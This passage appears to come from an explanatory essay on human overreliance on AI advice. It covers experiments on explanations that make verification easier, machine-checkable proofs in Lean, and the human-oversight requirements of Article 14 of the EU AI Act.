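The remedies so far try to make people more careful. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, instead consider how much effort it takes to check the AI's answer. They argue that people choose, not always consciously, between accepting the answer, doing the task themselves and using the explanation to verify the answer. An explanation reduces overreliance only if it makes verifying much easier. They suggest that many experiments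 have found no such effect because checking the explanation took about as much effort as doing the task. For example, someone answering questions about a passage may find it as hard to work through the AI's argument as to read the passage.

In a simple version of this account, a check is worth making if

chance that the AI is wrong × chance that the check reveals it × cost of missing the error > cost of the check

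Suppose a missed fault would take up two hours of the engineer's time, a check would reveal half of all wrong diagnoses, and she thinks the AI has a 20% chance of being wrong. The check is worth up to 0.2 × 0.5 × 120 = 12 minutes. If the AI's explanation fits her suspicion and she lowers her estimate to 5%, the check is worth only three minutes. She would now skip a ten-minute check but still make a one-minute one. Vasconcelos and colleagues didn't vary what people believed beforehand, but their account implies that people may still make quick checks even when a confirming explanation has made them overconfident.

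In a test of this account, online participants had to say which of four exits from a maze was the real one, with help from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. The AI explained each choice by highlighting a path to that exit. When the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall.

In small and medium-sized mazes, highlighting the path made no clear difference to how often people accepted wrong answers. In the largest mazes, which were tedious to solve alone, it led people to accept fewer wrong answers and made them more accurate overall. If they had only become more suspicious of every answer, their accuracy would probably have fallen, because most of the AI's answers were right. The explanations therefore seem to have helped people tell right answers from wrong ones.

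The explanation's format also affected how many wrong answers people accepted. When it listed the same path in words ("left, up, right"), people accepted as many wrong answers as they did with no explanation. When the path turned blue after crossing a wall, none of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong answer. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when each correct one earned them 50 cents instead of one cent. In a final experiment, people gave up more of their potential earnings to get explanations that were easier to check.

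*Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (Casolin, Salim and Newell, 2024) compared explanations that highlighted important features, explanations that showed similar examples, and a combination of the two in a study of 274 participants. None of them improved participants' reliance on the AI compared with advice alone. Explanations with examples seemed to make the AI's predictions easier to interpret, but people who saw them relied more on wrong advice.

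The two results are compatible because a path through a wall proves that the AI's route is wrong, while a highlighted feature shows at most what influenced the AI. A log entry cited as evidence that the fault is in module A is more like the highlighted feature, since the entry can be genuine even if the fault is in module B.

### Checks that don't depend on the reader

The blue path worked so well because software had already found the error, and people only had to notice the colour. Mathematics offers stronger examples. The Jacobian conjecture, from 1939, concerns functions that move points according to polynomial formulas. The Jacobian determinant describes how such a function stretches space near each point. According to the conjecture, if this determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, another set of polynomial formulas can undo the function.

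By July 2026, a counterexample found with the AI model Fable had shown that the Jacobian conjecture is false in three or more dimensions. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (July 2026), Terence Tao noted that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify, although a brute-force search would have been very unlikely to find it. A reader can calculate the determinant and confirm that the function sends two different points to the same place. The result doesn't depend on whether the reader previously believed the conjecture.

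Reviewers need more help with longer proofs. According to *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (Xena Project, November 2026), about 45% of the mathematics papers that OpenAI released in October 2026 came with code that lets a computer check the proof. The proof checker Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from its rules, however strange or familiar the argument looks. It therefore separates valid from invalid proofs almost perfectly, but only for the claim as written in the code. A person still has to confirm that the code states the theorem the paper describes, and she might miss a subtly wrong definition if she sees what she expects to see.

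Most oversight questions can't be put in this form. Nobody has a definition of a fair dismissal or good medical advice that a computer could apply. The truck stopped for a definite reason, but the logs may not contain enough evidence to establish it. Other claims have a clear test, but it takes years or costs more than the answer is worth. Vasconcelos and colleagues say they don't know whether their results extend to open-ended tasks or to questions without a correct answer.

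Software can often check part of an answer. For the truck, it could confirm that every log entry in the report exists and dates from after the last repair. This would catch some errors that the engineer might overlook in a welcome explanation. But if the report passes, she might also feel more confident in the diagnosis, which the software hasn't tested. Similarly, some participants in the coding study by Dissanayake and colleagues relied on supplied tests that missed the defect.

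### What European law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those that rank job applicants, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, watch for anomalies, interpret its output correctly, and override that output or stop the system. For systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions.

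These duties don't apply yet. An amendment postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety law already regulates (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026).

The article says that overseers must be able to remain aware of automation bias, which it describes as a tendency of "automatically relying or over-relying on the output", but it doesn't mention confirmation bias. A broad reading could include it, since a person who approves whatever she expected isn't overseeing the system effectively. But the engineer could be fully alert to automation bias and still approve a wrong diagnosis because she already believed it.

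Article 14 doesn't prescribe any of the tested procedures, such as judging first or considering the opposite. Vicente and Matute point out that current legislation doesn't define adequate human supervision. A provider might try to meet the duty on automation bias with an on-screen warning, but in Vicente and Matute's third experiment, a warning made no significant difference to people's decisions while the AI was in use.
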